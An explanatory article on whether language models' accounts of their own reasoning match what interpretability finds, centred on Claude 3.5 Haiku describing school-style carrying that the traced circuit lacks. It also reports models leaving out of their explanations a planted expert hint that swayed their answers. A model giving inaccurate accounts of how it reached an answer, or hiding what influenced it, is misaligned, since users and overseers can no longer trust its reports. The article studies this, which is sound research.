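# Language models' accounts of how they computed an answer, and what interpretability finds instead

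## An answer, the computation behind it, and the model's account of it

A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers train it on a vast body of human writing and then train it further to answer questions. A user who asks it how it reached an answer will usually get a first-person, step-by-step description of a method. Such a description is a *process account*. It may be plausible, meaning that a reader finds it convincing, without being faithful, meaning correct about what caused the answer. The *mechanism* is the internal computation that caused the answer, as far as experiments have established it. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of such computations.

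Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 95 when asked for 36+59. When asked how it got the answer, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced the computation in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) and found instead that one pathway estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit.

### How a model produces a token

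Models process text as *tokens*, each of which may be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Each model splits text in its own way. *PatchLens* (2026), a paper on interpretability tools for non-experts, gives the example of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which splits "Colosseum" into four tokens.

Each token enters the network as a vector, a long list of numbers, and the network then works on these vectors in a series of layers. A layer has two parts. *Attention* moves information between positions in the text: at each position it compares what that position is looking for with what other positions have to offer, and copies across a weighted mixture of the best matches. The second part, a multi-layer perceptron or MLP, works on each position separately and transforms what it finds there. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each adds its result to it, so that every position carries a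 running total from the first layer to the last, which researchers call the *residual stream*. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the stream after layer $\ell$ as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the stream once attention has made its addition (the formula leaves out a rescaling step). The plus signs matter for everything that follows. Because the final vector is a sum, researchers can ask how much each component put into it.

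After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities and picks a token. Each run through all the layers is a *forward pass* and produces one token. The program appends that token to the text and runs the network again to get the next one. The numbers the network computes during a run are its *activations*. They change with the text, while the model's weights stay fixed after training.

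Attention also has a direction. A position can draw on itself and on earlier positions, never on later ones.

### When the answer exists, and when the account does

A short answer to an addition problem, such as "95", takes one forward pass if the model treats it as one token. Any adding must happen inside the network by the end of that pass, before the model writes anything. If the user then asks how the model got the answer, the reply runs to a few dozen tokens. Each token takes its own forward pass, and all of these passes come after the one that produced "95".

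While the model writes its account, the later passes can use the visible text, which includes the sum, the answer and the follow-up question. They can also use traces of the computation that produced 95. No position receives information from later ones, so adding text doesn't change the internal states at earlier positions. *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) states this property formally as causal prefix invariance. In practice, the program stores part of those states, the "keys" and "values" that attention uses to look up earlier positions, and reuses them for each new token. A passage reproduced in *Latent Introspection* (2026) goes further and calls it "architecturally incorrect" to claim that models cannot, even in principle, introspect on their earlier internal states.

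That is right about the architecture, but it shows only that the model has a route to its earlier computation. A model trained on thousands of worked sums could produce the same sentence about carrying the 1 from the visible text alone, without using any stored trace of the computation. The route is also limited, because attention at a given layer can reach only what earlier positions held on entering that layer. The late stages of the earlier computation become available only in the late layers of a new pass, when few layers remain to turn them into words.

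### Reasoning written before the answer

A model can also write first and answer afterwards. Text of this kind is a *chain of thought*, and its place in the sequence gives it a power that an explanation given afterwards lacks. *CRAFT* (2026), a paper on explainable AI in mobile networks, puts the difference in terms of probabilities. Let $x$ be the question, $t$ the reasoning and $y$ the answer. With a chain of thought the model generates

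$$p(t, y \mid x) = p(t \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, t)$$

so the answer depends on the reasoning as well as the question. For an account $e$ that follows the answer, the order of generation is

$$p(y, e \mid x) = p(y \mid x)\, p(e \mid x, y)$$

and $e$ appears nowhere among the things that $y$ depends on. No wording of the account could have made the answer come out differently.

The text of a chain of thought can help cause the model's answer, but it does not always do so. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) gave five fairly small open models four kinds of two-choice question, including whether a historical statement contains an anachronism and whether a conclusion follows from its premises. They then took cases the models had got right and replaced the written reasoning with three dots. In 18 of the 20 pairings of model and task, no more than a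 fifth of the answers changed, so the models mostly gave the same answers without the text.

Models could still be misled by their written reasoning. When the researchers inserted reasoning with a planted mistake, every model flipped more than half its answers on the anachronism task, even though written reasoning improved accuracy least on that task. On logical deduction, the reasoning often helped produce the answer. Gemma 2 9B's accuracy, for example, rose from 65.4% without it to 89.6% with it. The same model may thus rely on its written reasoning for one kind of question and, for another, only add reasoning to an answer it has already reached.

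### Features and attribution graphs

Researchers need units they can name before they can check a model's account against the mechanism. Single neurons work poorly because a typical neuron responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons, so they spread each concept over many neurons. Researchers therefore look for *features*, which are directions or units in the activations that respond to one recognisable property, such as a mention of Texas or a number ending in 6. They label a feature mostly by reading the text that activates it most strongly, so the label is a human judgement and sometimes a rough one.

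To explain an answer, researchers need to know how the features affected one another as well as which ones were active. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind the addition finding. The researchers train a second set of components to reproduce the output of the model's MLPs using features, up to 30 million of them for Claude 3.5 Haiku, and substitute these components for the originals. For each prompt they study, they add correction terms for the substitutes' errors so that the output matches the real model's exactly. They then calculate how much each active feature contributed to each later feature and to the output token, and draw the results as an *attribution graph*. Even a short prompt can yield millions of connections, so they prune the graph, typically to a tenth of its nodes, which reduces the behaviour explained by about a fifth.

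One of the simplest graphs comes from the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". The model might have memorised the pairing of Dallas and Austin, or it might have first identified Texas as the state. In the graph that Lindsey and colleagues obtained, features for Dallas feed into features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". The graph also shows a direct path from Dallas to "Austin".

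A graph like this is a hypothesis about the real model, because the substitute can reach the same output by other means. When Ameisen and colleagues ran a substitute for a small 18-layer model without the corrections, it picked the same next token as the original only half the time. The method also takes attention patterns as given, so it shows what information moved between positions but not why. Lindsey and colleagues report satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published are drawn from those successes.

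### Probes, and why interventions count for more

A *linear probe*, which takes much less work, is a simple classifier that researchers train to read one piece of information from a model's activations. Cox and colleagues took the activations at the last token before the reasoning began. They averaged them over questions the model went on to answer "yes", did the same for "no", and subtracted one average from the other. The result is a direction, and the probe predicts the answer to a new question from how far its activations lie along that direction. On three of the four tasks the probe predicted the answer well, with AUROC above 0.9 in all but one pairing of model and task (0.5 is guessing, 1.0 is perfect). On logical deduction, where the models needed their written reasoning most, the scores fell to between 0.69 and 0.88.

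The probe's high accuracy shows that the information is present in the activations, but it does not by itself show that the models' answers were fixed in advance. Barez and colleagues explain that activations can hold information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses, and that a probe may also detect something merely correlated with the property it was meant to find. A sufficiently flexible probe can even succeed on noise, so careful researchers also train one on random labels for comparison.

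Whether the model uses it takes an experiment. In an *intervention*, researchers change an activation while the model runs and watch the output. A common version, activation patching, replaces the activations of some component $S$ with values from a run on a different input, or with zeros or averages, and measures the effect as

$$s_S(x) = M(f(x)) - M(f(x_{[S \leftarrow \tilde h_S]}))$$

where $f(x)$ is the normal run, $\tilde h_S$ stands for the substituted values, and $M$ is some measure of the output, for instance how strongly the model favours the right answer over a wrong one. The input and the rest of the network stay the same, so any difference must come from the change to $S$. Observation gives no such guarantee, since two things that vary together may both follow from a third.

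The Dallas graph passed tests of this kind. Suppressing the Dallas features in the real model weakened the Texas features but had little effect on those for naming a capital. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened those for naming a capital but had little effect on the Texas features. Lindsey and colleagues then replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento", which a memorised link between the words Dallas and Austin would be unlikely to produce.

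Cox and colleagues tested their probes in a similar way, by adding the probe's direction to the activations while the model wrote its reasoning. Because a large enough push in any direction will disturb a network, they also tried pushes of equal size in random directions at right angles to the probe's. The probe's direction flipped more answers, and the gap was widest in the larger models. The random pushes also had a sizeable effect, tending towards the 50% expected from guessing on a two-way question. In a reasoning model, neither kind of push flipped many answers. The written reasoning sometimes changed to support the imposed answer. One model, pushed towards "yes" on a question about sport, wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player.

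Interventions can also miss parts of the computation. Removing a component may change nothing even if the model was using it, because another pathway can take over. And when researchers describe "the mechanism" behind a behaviour, they nearly always mean only the part that has been found. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit, the set of connected components that researchers hold responsible for a behaviour, typically accounts for 60–80% of the variation in that behaviour.

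### What an account can claim

Suppose a model gives this account of its answer: "I worked out that Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin." The account contains three claims, and each needs a different test.

According to the model's account, the word "Dallas" mattered. This is a claim about *influence*, meaning which parts of the input affected the answer. Researchers can check it without examining the network's internals by changing or deleting the word, running the model again and comparing the answers. The same test shows whether a hint in the question affected the answer of a model that never mentions the hint.

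The claim that the model represented Texas before answering Austin is about *content*, meaning the intermediate results the network held. A probe or a feature can show that the information about Texas was present, and if replacing it with California changes the answer, the model was using it.

The account also gives an order of work, first the state and then its capital. This is a claim about *procedure*, the steps that turned the intermediate results into the answer. To check it, a researcher has to establish which steps fed into which. Such an account can be correct but incomplete, as this one would be, because the shortcut from Dallas to Austin was also active.

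Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) use a similar division in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, where they train models to answer three kinds of questions about a network's internals. The first is which inputs activate a given feature, which concerns content. The second is how the output would change without a given part of the input, which concerns influence. The third is how the output would change if someone replaced a given activation. This comes closest to procedure, but knowing that an activation matters to the output is not enough to determine what operation the network performed with it.

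An account can get one of these right and another wrong. The model's account of adding 36 and 59 correctly identifies both numbers as influences on the answer, 95, but its description of carrying is wrong. Procedure is also the hardest of the three to check. Most current methods for finding circuits explain the choice of a single token, so a one-token answer is about the easiest case to study. Barez and colleagues note that computations spread over many tokens remain difficult to isolate and summarise.

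## How Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, and how it said it did

The addition case comes from two papers that Anthropic published together in March 2025. Ameisen and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's lightweight production model at the time, completed the prompt "calc: 36+59=". The model has to combine both numbers at the last token, the equals sign, and produce 95. Lindsey and colleagues then asked the model how it had got the answer and compared its account with the trace.

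### Identifying the features

Addition allows a stricter check on a feature's label than reading the texts that activate it, because the researchers could test every pair of numbers from 0 to 99. They ran the prompt for all 10,000 sums and recorded how strongly each feature activated at the equals sign. They then plotted each feature's activity on a grid they call an operand plot, with the first number along one axis and the second along the other.

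The shapes on these plots show what each feature responds to. A feature for the rough size of the sum appears as a diagonal band, because pairs with the same total lie on a diagonal. One that responds to the last digits of both numbers appears as dots spaced ten squares apart. One that responds when a particular number in the pair is near 57 appears as a stripe.

The plots also revealed mislabeled features. From text examples alone, Ameisen and colleagues had taken one feature to mean "the sum ends in 5", because a number ending in 5 tended to follow. The plot showed that it responded only when one number ended in 6 and the other in 9. An ideal "ends in 5" feature would be active on 1,000 of the 10,000 squares, and an ideal "6 and 9" feature on only 200. The researchers made numerous errors of this kind even on a task as orderly as addition, and they expect labels to be worse for subjects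 such as refusals, for which no such grid exists.

### From two numbers to 95

Three kinds of feature do most of the work. "Add" features respond to one of the two numbers, "lookup" features to a combination of both, and "sum" features to some property of the result. They form separate paths for the size of the sum and for its last digit:

| Kind of feature | Path for the size | Path for the last digit |
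|---|---|---|
| Add | add something near 57 | add something ending in 9 |
| Lookup | something near 36 plus something near 60 | something ending in 6 plus something ending in 9 |
| Sum | the sum is near 92 | the sum ends in 5 |

The labels in the middle column are approximate, so they don't quite add up. The table also omits a medium-precision path that Ameisen and colleagues found, which helps narrow down the size of the sum.

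The lookup step may look redundant, since a feature for "the sum is 5" could apparently read the two numbers and respond to their total. The way features work rules this out. A feature adds up its weighted inputs and activates only if the total is above zero. If it reads two numbers directly, its total $t$ is one amount that depends on the first number plus another that depends on the second. It follows that

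$$t(1,4) + t(2,3) = t(1,3) + t(2,4)$$

because both sides contain the same amounts. A feature for "the sum is 5" has to activate for 1+4 and for 2+3, so the left side is positive. At least one total on the right must then be positive too, and the feature will wrongly activate for 1+3 or for 2+4. The network therefore needs a step in between. Each lookup feature covers a limited set of pairs, and a sum feature such as "ends in 5" collects the results of several of them, including 6 with 9 and 7 with 8. Lindsey and colleagues compare this to the table of one-digit sums that many people know by heart.

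The paths combine in the model's scores for the next token. The last-digit features raise the scores of 5, 15, 25 and so on to 95, and the size features raise those of numbers around the low nineties. Both sets raise the score of only one number, 95. Until the very last layers, almost none of the features that Ameisen and colleagues examined represents the complete answer.

### Why an estimate and a last digit are enough

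Suppose the estimate narrows the answer to the ten numbers from 88 to 97, a range made up for this example. Any ten consecutive whole numbers include exactly one that ends in 5, which here is 95. The model doesn't have to carry, because the estimate already includes the extra ten from 6+9.

The two methods would also go wrong in different ways. A pupil who forgets to carry the 1 writes 85. In the imagined version of the model's method, the answer is wrong only if the window is off. If the window is three too low, at 85–94, the only number in it ending in 5 is 85. If it is eight too high, at 96–105, the only one is 105. An answer of 85 would therefore fit either method, while 105 would point to a bad estimate. This comparison is also an illustration and isn't based on Haiku's actual mistakes.

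*AI-rithmetic* (2026) sorts the errors that newer models make on long sums. Most of them look like slips in the school method, with columns misaligned or a carry mishandled. These two types account for 87.9% of the errors by Claude Opus 4.1 and 92.4% of those by Gemini 2.5 Pro. But they are weak evidence of how a model adds two small numbers before it has written anything, because a long answer takes many tokens and the model can use the digits it has already written to produce the next ones.

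### What happened when researchers altered the features

The clearest test of a lookup feature used text in which the addition was implicit, a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, published in 1995. The journal began in 1960, so the year of any volume is 1959 plus the volume number, and a model that fills in the year is in effect adding 36 to 1959. Lindsey and colleagues found the 6-and-9 lookup feature active at that point. When they replaced it with the feature for 9 and 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected, since 9+9 ends in 8. The 6-and-9 feature was also active in a table of astronomical measurements, where a period that began at minute 6 and lasted about 39 minutes had to end at minute 45.

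Ameisen and colleagues intervened on 36+59 by setting groups of features to the negative of their normal values. Suppressing the feature for a number ending in 6 shut down the whole last-digit path but left the estimate near 92 mostly intact, and the model confidently answered 98, which ends in the digit you would get by adding 9 to itself. By the same logic, suppressing the feature for 9 should give 92, since 6 plus 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. The researchers advise readers to be skeptical of such number-matching.

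These results show that the last-digit features affect the last digit of the answer. They are weaker evidence that the model doesn't carry, because 6+9 and 9+9 both produce a 1 to carry, and the school method would also give 98 and 1998. Swapping in digits that add up to less than ten would distinguish the methods better. With 1 and 2 in the last place, for example, the school method would carry nothing and give 83, while an unchanged estimate of around 92, combined with a last digit of 3, would give 93.

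Suppressing the 6-and-9 lookup feature gives better evidence that the model makes a separate estimate. Its answers then spread over a range of about five numbers, much as they would if it had a good estimate of the sum but no reliable last digit. The operand plots also support this interpretation, because they show features for approximate sums, which the school method doesn't use, and the graph connects these features to the answer.

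### The model's account

In a conversation, Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for the sum of 36 and 59 in one word, and it answered 95. When they asked it to explain briefly how it got that, it replied that it had added the ones to make 15, "carried the 1", and added the tens as 3+5+1=9.

To check whether the model used a different method in conversation than on the bare prompt, the researchers made a second attribution graph for the conversation, working back from the answer 95. They found the same set of input, add, lookup and sum features, so one can compare the model's account directly with the circuit.

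The model's account is partly correct. The 6 and the 9 did combine to give the final digit, 5, by something like a memorised table. The rest of the account does not match the published graph, which has no step that carries a 1 from the ones to the tens and none that adds 3, 5 and 1. The graph also contains an estimate of the whole sum, which the account leaves out.

Lindsey and colleagues say the model has no "metacognitive" insight into this capability, and they attribute the mismatch to two separate learning processes. The model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text. It learned to do sums through adjustments to its weights that improved its predictions, and nothing in that process required the method to resemble the explanations. In its summary for general readers, Anthropic says only that the mismatch may reflect this difference.

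The caution is reasonable because the second graph ends at 95, so it shows what produced the answer but not what produced the words "carried the 1" some tokens later. The claim that the account came from imitation is an inference from how developers train models, and a fuller argument for it needs other evidence.

### How much an attribution graph can establish

The mismatch between Haiku's explanation and the circuit depends on the circuit being right, and the circuit comes from a substitute for the real model. In Haiku, the outputs of the substitute components differed from those of the original MLPs by 21.7% on a normalised measure. Correction terms make up the difference and appear in the graph as "error nodes". These feed into other features but have no inputs and no interpretable meaning, so the graph leaves part of the computation unexplained. The graph is therefore stronger evidence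 that an estimate contributed to the answer than that no carrying took place, since an error node might hide a missing step.

Sometimes there are too many error nodes to trace a computation. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for malware with scrambled spelling, which it refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from.

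The graphs do not explain attention, which for some questions is the part worth explaining. When asked which year the Second World War ended, Haiku correctly chose option B, 1945. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature that marks text following "(B)", but did not show how the model had recognised 1945 as the right year. This limitation matters less for addition, because the step of interest is what the MLPs do with the two numbers once attention has brought them together.

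Graphs also omit inactive features, even when their inactivity matters. Haiku has features that promote a "can't answer" reply, and familiar names suppress them. Explaining why the model answered a question may require knowing what suppressed these features, but graphs leave them out unless a researcher already suspects their role and adds them.

The interventions are only a coarse check on these findings. Ameisen and colleagues usually altered several features at once, tried the change at different layers and used the layer with the strongest effect. They also measured how well the substitute model predicts the effects of such changes in the real model. One layer after a change, the two models' responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means they point in the same direction. The discrepancies grew considerably from layer to layer. Some of the agreement comes from the method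 itself, because the intervention prevents knock-on effects within the layers it covers. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's actual output, such as the switch from 1995 to 1998.

Addition is one of the published successes, which the researchers call a biased sample. The case therefore shows that a model's account can differ from its mechanism, but not how often this happens.

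### A trial on a mechanism already known

Researchers can test the method on a mechanism they already roughly understand. *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, does this with GPT-2 Small, a small older model. It uses prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", which should be completed with a number above 11. Hanna, Liu and Variengien had already identified neurons in GPT-2 Small that promote later years and suppress earlier ones.

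Circuit tracing recovered much of this. The most influential features included several that promote larger numbers, which the researchers found without the laborious experiments of the original study. They also found a feature that promotes even numbers after odd ones and, in ordinary text, responds just before the second half of a pair such as "pros and cons".

The picture was less tidy than the original, though. One feature responded only when the starting year was 11, more like an entry in a list than a comparison. Another fairly influential feature promoted small numbers, which is the wrong direction for the task. The most influential feature for one of the likely answers promoted large numbers almost regardless of the starting year, so it could favour 62 as the end year even for a war that began in 1790. In its text examples, though, this feature seemed to respond to later years in a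 sequence.

Goodfire could not explain these discrepancies. The researchers suggest that calculating each feature's effect in isolation misses how features work together, and that choosing features from a single prompt may have brought in some irrelevant ones. The 36+59 graph also comes from a single prompt, but the operand plots cover all 10,000 sums, and the interventions tested groups of features inside the model itself. The broad division into size and last digit therefore has more support than the graph alone would give it, though the exact role of any one feature is less certain.

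### One circuit with some support, and one reply

Evidence from other models also supports the circuit. Ameisen and colleagues found the same structure in their small 18-layer model. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports similar features in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which comes from a different developer. This study examined the model's own neurons rather than a trained substitute. On another set of 10,000 sums, it found neurons for the last digit of the sum and for its tens digit. Researchers still disagree about how such pieces fit together. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025), for instance, describes separate circuits for each digit position.

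The account has no comparable support, because Lindsey and colleagues report only one reply from Haiku to one question. They don't say how often Haiku would mention carrying if asked repeatedly, or whether it would do so for 20+30, where there is nothing to carry. The wording may also matter, since a request for a brief explanation invites the kind of answer one would give a pupil. Asking Haiku whether it had estimated the sum first might have drawn a different reply.

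No published study appears to have repeated the comparison on newer models with many sums and many replies. The closest work covers other tasks. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) examines carrying in thousands of short passages from models' solutions to four- and six-digit sums, but the models wrote these steps before they answered. *NeuroFaith* (2025) scores models' explanations against their internal states, but for two-step reasoning questions and classification.

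In the closest parallel, *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) gave four open models multiple-choice questions along with a sentence claiming that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. In three of the models, this sentence raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. After answering, the models had to explain their choice. Three of the four gave the expert's view as a reason in at most 1.8% of cases, and the fourth did so in 6.4%. The mismatch holds over a large set of questions, but it concerns which parts of the input influenced the answer, not whether a model can describe the steps of a calculation.

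Eftekharizadeh also looked inside the models for signs that they used the expert's sentence while writing explanations that left it out. In one model, a direction in the activations identified the suggested option very accurately, and altering it changed what the model was likely to write. But a direction fitted in the same way to scrambled labels produced 61–76% of the same effect, so most of the effect had nothing to do with which option the expert had named. One model passed one of the tests, though that test compared alterations of unequal size. The study leaves open whether the models used the information without mentioning it. Similarly, Haiku's inaccurate reply about carrying does not establish that the later passes made no use of the earlier computation.

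## Other findings on how models do arithmetic

Haiku's reply about carrying might be more accurate than it looks if researchers are wrong about how models add. Several groups have studied addition in models with public weights, and their descriptions differ. Some describe circles, one describes a collection of separate rules, and one describes digit columns similar to those in the school method.

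### Numbers as positions on circles

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on all sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The models answered 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of them correctly. In GPT-J, the vector for a number changed partly along a straight line as the number grew and partly in repeating cycles. The researchers therefore modelled the vector for a number $a$ as a weighted combination of $a$ itself and the pairs

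$$\cos\left(\frac{2\pi a}{T}\right),\ \sin\left(\frac{2\pi a}{T}\right) \quad \text{for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100$$

Each pair gives a point that moves around a circle and returns to its starting place after $T$ steps. The period-10 circle has one position for each last digit, and the period-2 circle separates odd numbers from even ones. The straight-line term stretches the circles into a helix, the shape of a coiled spring.

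The helix thus uses nine functions to approximate a vector of 4,096 numbers. To test it, the researchers ran GPT-J on a sum with the first number changed, then replaced the activations at that number with the helix approximation of those for the original number. At the best layer, this raised the score of the original answer by 7.21. Using the real activations raised it by 8.34, and a polynomial with the same number of terms raised it by only 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in scrambled order did not work.

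A model that represents numbers as angles can add them by rotation, like moving a clock's hand forward by a number of hours. This method is called the "clock" algorithm. In GPT-J, attention in layers 9 to 14 mostly copies the helices for the two numbers to the final position, the MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later MLPs turn it into scores for the answer.

What remains unexplained is the addition itself. Rotating one angle by another takes a calculation such as

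$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

and Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the MLPs do something of the kind, but they could not isolate it. They also found the sum's helix less influential in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other two models, and they allow that the clock may be one method among several.

### Six plus eight on six circles

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, went further with Llama 3.1 8B and traced most of the addition step to a single MLP, at layer 18. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* presents the same work to general readers, so the two count as one piece of evidence. The researchers found circles with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. On each circle the MLP needs only the remainder that the sum leaves when divided by the period. For 6+8 the remainders are:

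| Period | 6 becomes | 8 becomes | The sum becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 10 | 6 | 8 | 4 |
| 20 | 6 | 8 | 14 |
| 50 | 6 | 8 | 14 |
| 100 | 6 | 8 | 14 |

The first three circles determine only the last digit, since 4, 14, 24 and 34 all give the same three remainders. The larger circles are needed to tell these numbers apart. On the period-20 circle, 4 and 14 lie opposite each other, and on the period-100 circle the next number at the same position as 14 is 114.

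The small circles still help separate neighbouring numbers, which are half a turn apart on the period-2 circle but only 3.6 degrees apart on the period-100 circle. When Feucht and colleagues switched off the two neurons for the period-2 circle, probability moved from the right answer to its neighbours.

On the period-10 circle, 8 plus 6 wraps around to 4. A pupil would write the 4 and carry the ten to the next column. The circles need no carrying step, because adding 8 and 6 on those with longer periods gives 14 directly.

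The researchers identified 28 neurons that write to these circles, about 0.2% of the neurons in that MLP. Switching them off cut accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%. Switching off all the other neurons in the MLP instead left accuracy at 86%. Most of the new errors involved two large numbers, so the list probably misses some neurons for the larger circles.

### August plus six

Llama also uses the same neurons for calculations with months, weekdays and hours. Feucht and colleagues found that it answers "what month is six months after August?" by treating August as 8, adding 6 to get 14, and converting 14 to February in later layers. It does not move around a circle of twelve to get the answer, although it represents the months on one.

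Their best evidence comes from moving activations between prompts. When they moved the part that encodes the result of the August question into an unrelated addition prompt, the model tended to answer 14. Across such swaps, it gave the predicted number in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high. It never answered with a month. The swaps also gave different results for 9 and 21, although both lead to September, so the model must have held the sum before reducing it to a month. Even on questions the model got wrong, such as twenty months after October, the swap revealed the correct sum 63% of the time.

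Steering was less convincing, because the researchers had to enlarge the circles to ten times their natural size to change the month by moving the activations around them. Goodfire therefore calls the story "compelling, but incomplete". The researchers also did not work out how the model gets from 14 to February.

### A collection of rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, reached a different conclusion about some of the same models. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two versions of Llama 3 on all four basic operations. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to reproduce most of the models' behaviour, and each seemed to follow a simple rule. One neuron in Llama 3 8B responds to subtractions with results between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond when a number is even, or when the result leaves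 a particular remainder.

Each rule adds a little to the score of the right number, and the model outputs that number because many rules raise its score at once. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics" and say the model doesn't follow any single, cohesive algorithm. An automatic procedure matched 91% of the most important neurons to at least one type of rule, but it counted any overlap above 60% between a neuron's behaviour and the rule as a match, so some matches may be loose.

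Switching off the neurons for one type of rule lowered accuracy more on problems where the rule applied than on others. The average drop was 29 points from 95%, as one would expect if other rules still supported the answer.

A follow-up study suggests that these neurons don't depend much on how a problem is worded. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, gave three Llama 3 models the same calculations as bare sums, Python code and word problems, and found a core of neurons common to all three forms. When a model got a calculation right in one form but wrong in another, copying these neurons' activations from the successful run corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction, while copying random neurons' activations corrected almost none. This gives some reason to think that findings from bare sums apply to other wordings,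 although the study used base models, which have had no training in conversation.

### One circuit per digit

*Modular Arithmetic* gives the description closest to the school method. "Modular" here refers to separate modules, not remainders. The study covers Llama 3 8B and 70B, Olmo 2 7B and Gemma 2 9B. For each digit position, the researchers selected the neurons whose activity best distinguished the pairs of digits being added there. They then copied one group's activations from one sum to another. When they copied the activations of the units neurons from 261+512=773 into 347+231=578, the answer changed to 573, which has the last digit of the first answer and the hundreds and tens digits of the second.

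In Llama 3 8B, this kind of swap changed the units digit exactly as intended in 51% of additions, the tens digit in 33% and the hundreds digit in 68.5%. The rates were about half as high in the 70B model. The groups are also large. In Llama 3 8B, an average of 60.3% of the MLP neurons in a layer belong to one of them, which is far more than 28 or 200 neurons.

These sums involved no carrying, so the tens digit of each answer was the sum of the two tens digits. A group of neurons that adds the tens column would therefore behave just like one that represents the tens digit of the whole answer.

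The researchers also ran a smaller test with carries. They copied the units neurons from 347+415, where 7+5 makes 12, into 347+231. If those neurons also held the carry, the answer should have changed from 578 to 582. Instead, it mostly shifted towards 572, which has the new last digit but no carry. The researchers infer that a separate mechanism handles carrying. But a model that estimated the size of the sum on another path, as Haiku does, would also tend to keep its old tens digit. A more informative test would copy the tens neurons from 347+415 and check whether the tens digit becomes 5, the sum of the column alone, or 6, which includes the carry.

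### Looking one column ahead

Carrying is harder to avoid for a model that writes a number one digit at a time. Gemma 2 and Mistral 7B do this, so they must write the hundreds digit before the tens and units. To write the 4 in 147+255=402, the model must already account for a carry that starts in the units and passes through the tens.

Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, in *The Lookahead Limitation*, propose that these models look only one column ahead. Let $t$ be the sum of the digits in the next column, and $c_{\max}$ the largest carry that could enter that column, which is 1 when adding two numbers. The carry out of that column must then be one of

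$$\left\lfloor \frac{t}{10} \right\rfloor \quad\text{or}\quad \left\lfloor \frac{t + c_{\max}}{10} \right\rfloor$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. If the two agree, the model knows the carry. For 147+293, the tens make 13 or 14, and either way there is a 1 to carry. For 147+255, they make 9 or 10, and the model has to guess.

The models struggled where this rule predicts they would. On test sets of 100 sums each, they often got the first digit wrong when the tens digits added up to exactly 9, and usually got it right otherwise. Probing results fit the same pattern, since a probe could read the last digit with less than 24% accuracy while Gemma and Mistral were producing the first of three digits. Baeumel and colleagues also report finding a circuit that passes on the carry from the next column, and they confirmed its role by intervening on it.

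The rule predicts 97.4% accuracy on the first digit when adding two numbers and 88% for four, where carries can be larger. Both figures are calculated as if every column total were equally likely. But if digits are evenly distributed, 10 of the 100 possible pairs add up to 9, so the prediction for two numbers should be closer to 95%. Gemma 2 9B reached 98.8%, above either prediction for two numbers, so it must have another way to resolve many of the cases the rule leaves uncertain.

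A rough estimate of the total could also explain some of the errors. When the tens digits add up to 9, the answer is always within ten of a multiple of 100, where a rough estimate would leave the first digit uncertain. The models' mistakes also tend to be close to the right answer. After wrongly starting the answer to 246+155=401 with a 3, a model typically writes 391, not 301. Sums such as 252+153=405 would help to separate the explanations, because looking one column ahead settles the first digit but a rough estimate might not. However, the main test groups such sums with easier ones.

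### Carries inside the network

Yan (2025), in *Addition in Four Movements*, looked for carries in Llama 3 8B Instruct, a general-purpose language model. Linear probes trained to detect a carry in the units, tens or hundreds began to improve around layer 14 and were almost perfect by layer 19, so the model does contain information about carrying. But probes for the sum reached full accuracy at about the same depth, and the carries can be worked out from the two numbers and their sum. The carry information could therefore be a by-product of the answer, and Yan did not alter it to see whether the answer changed.

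The clearest evidence of a carrying step is older and comes from much smaller networks. Kruthoff (2024), in *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, trained two-layer transformers only on three-digit addition until they made no mistakes. The first layer adds the digits in each column and separates totals of ten or more from smaller ones. In the second layer, attention determines which columns need a carried 1, and the last MLP adds it.

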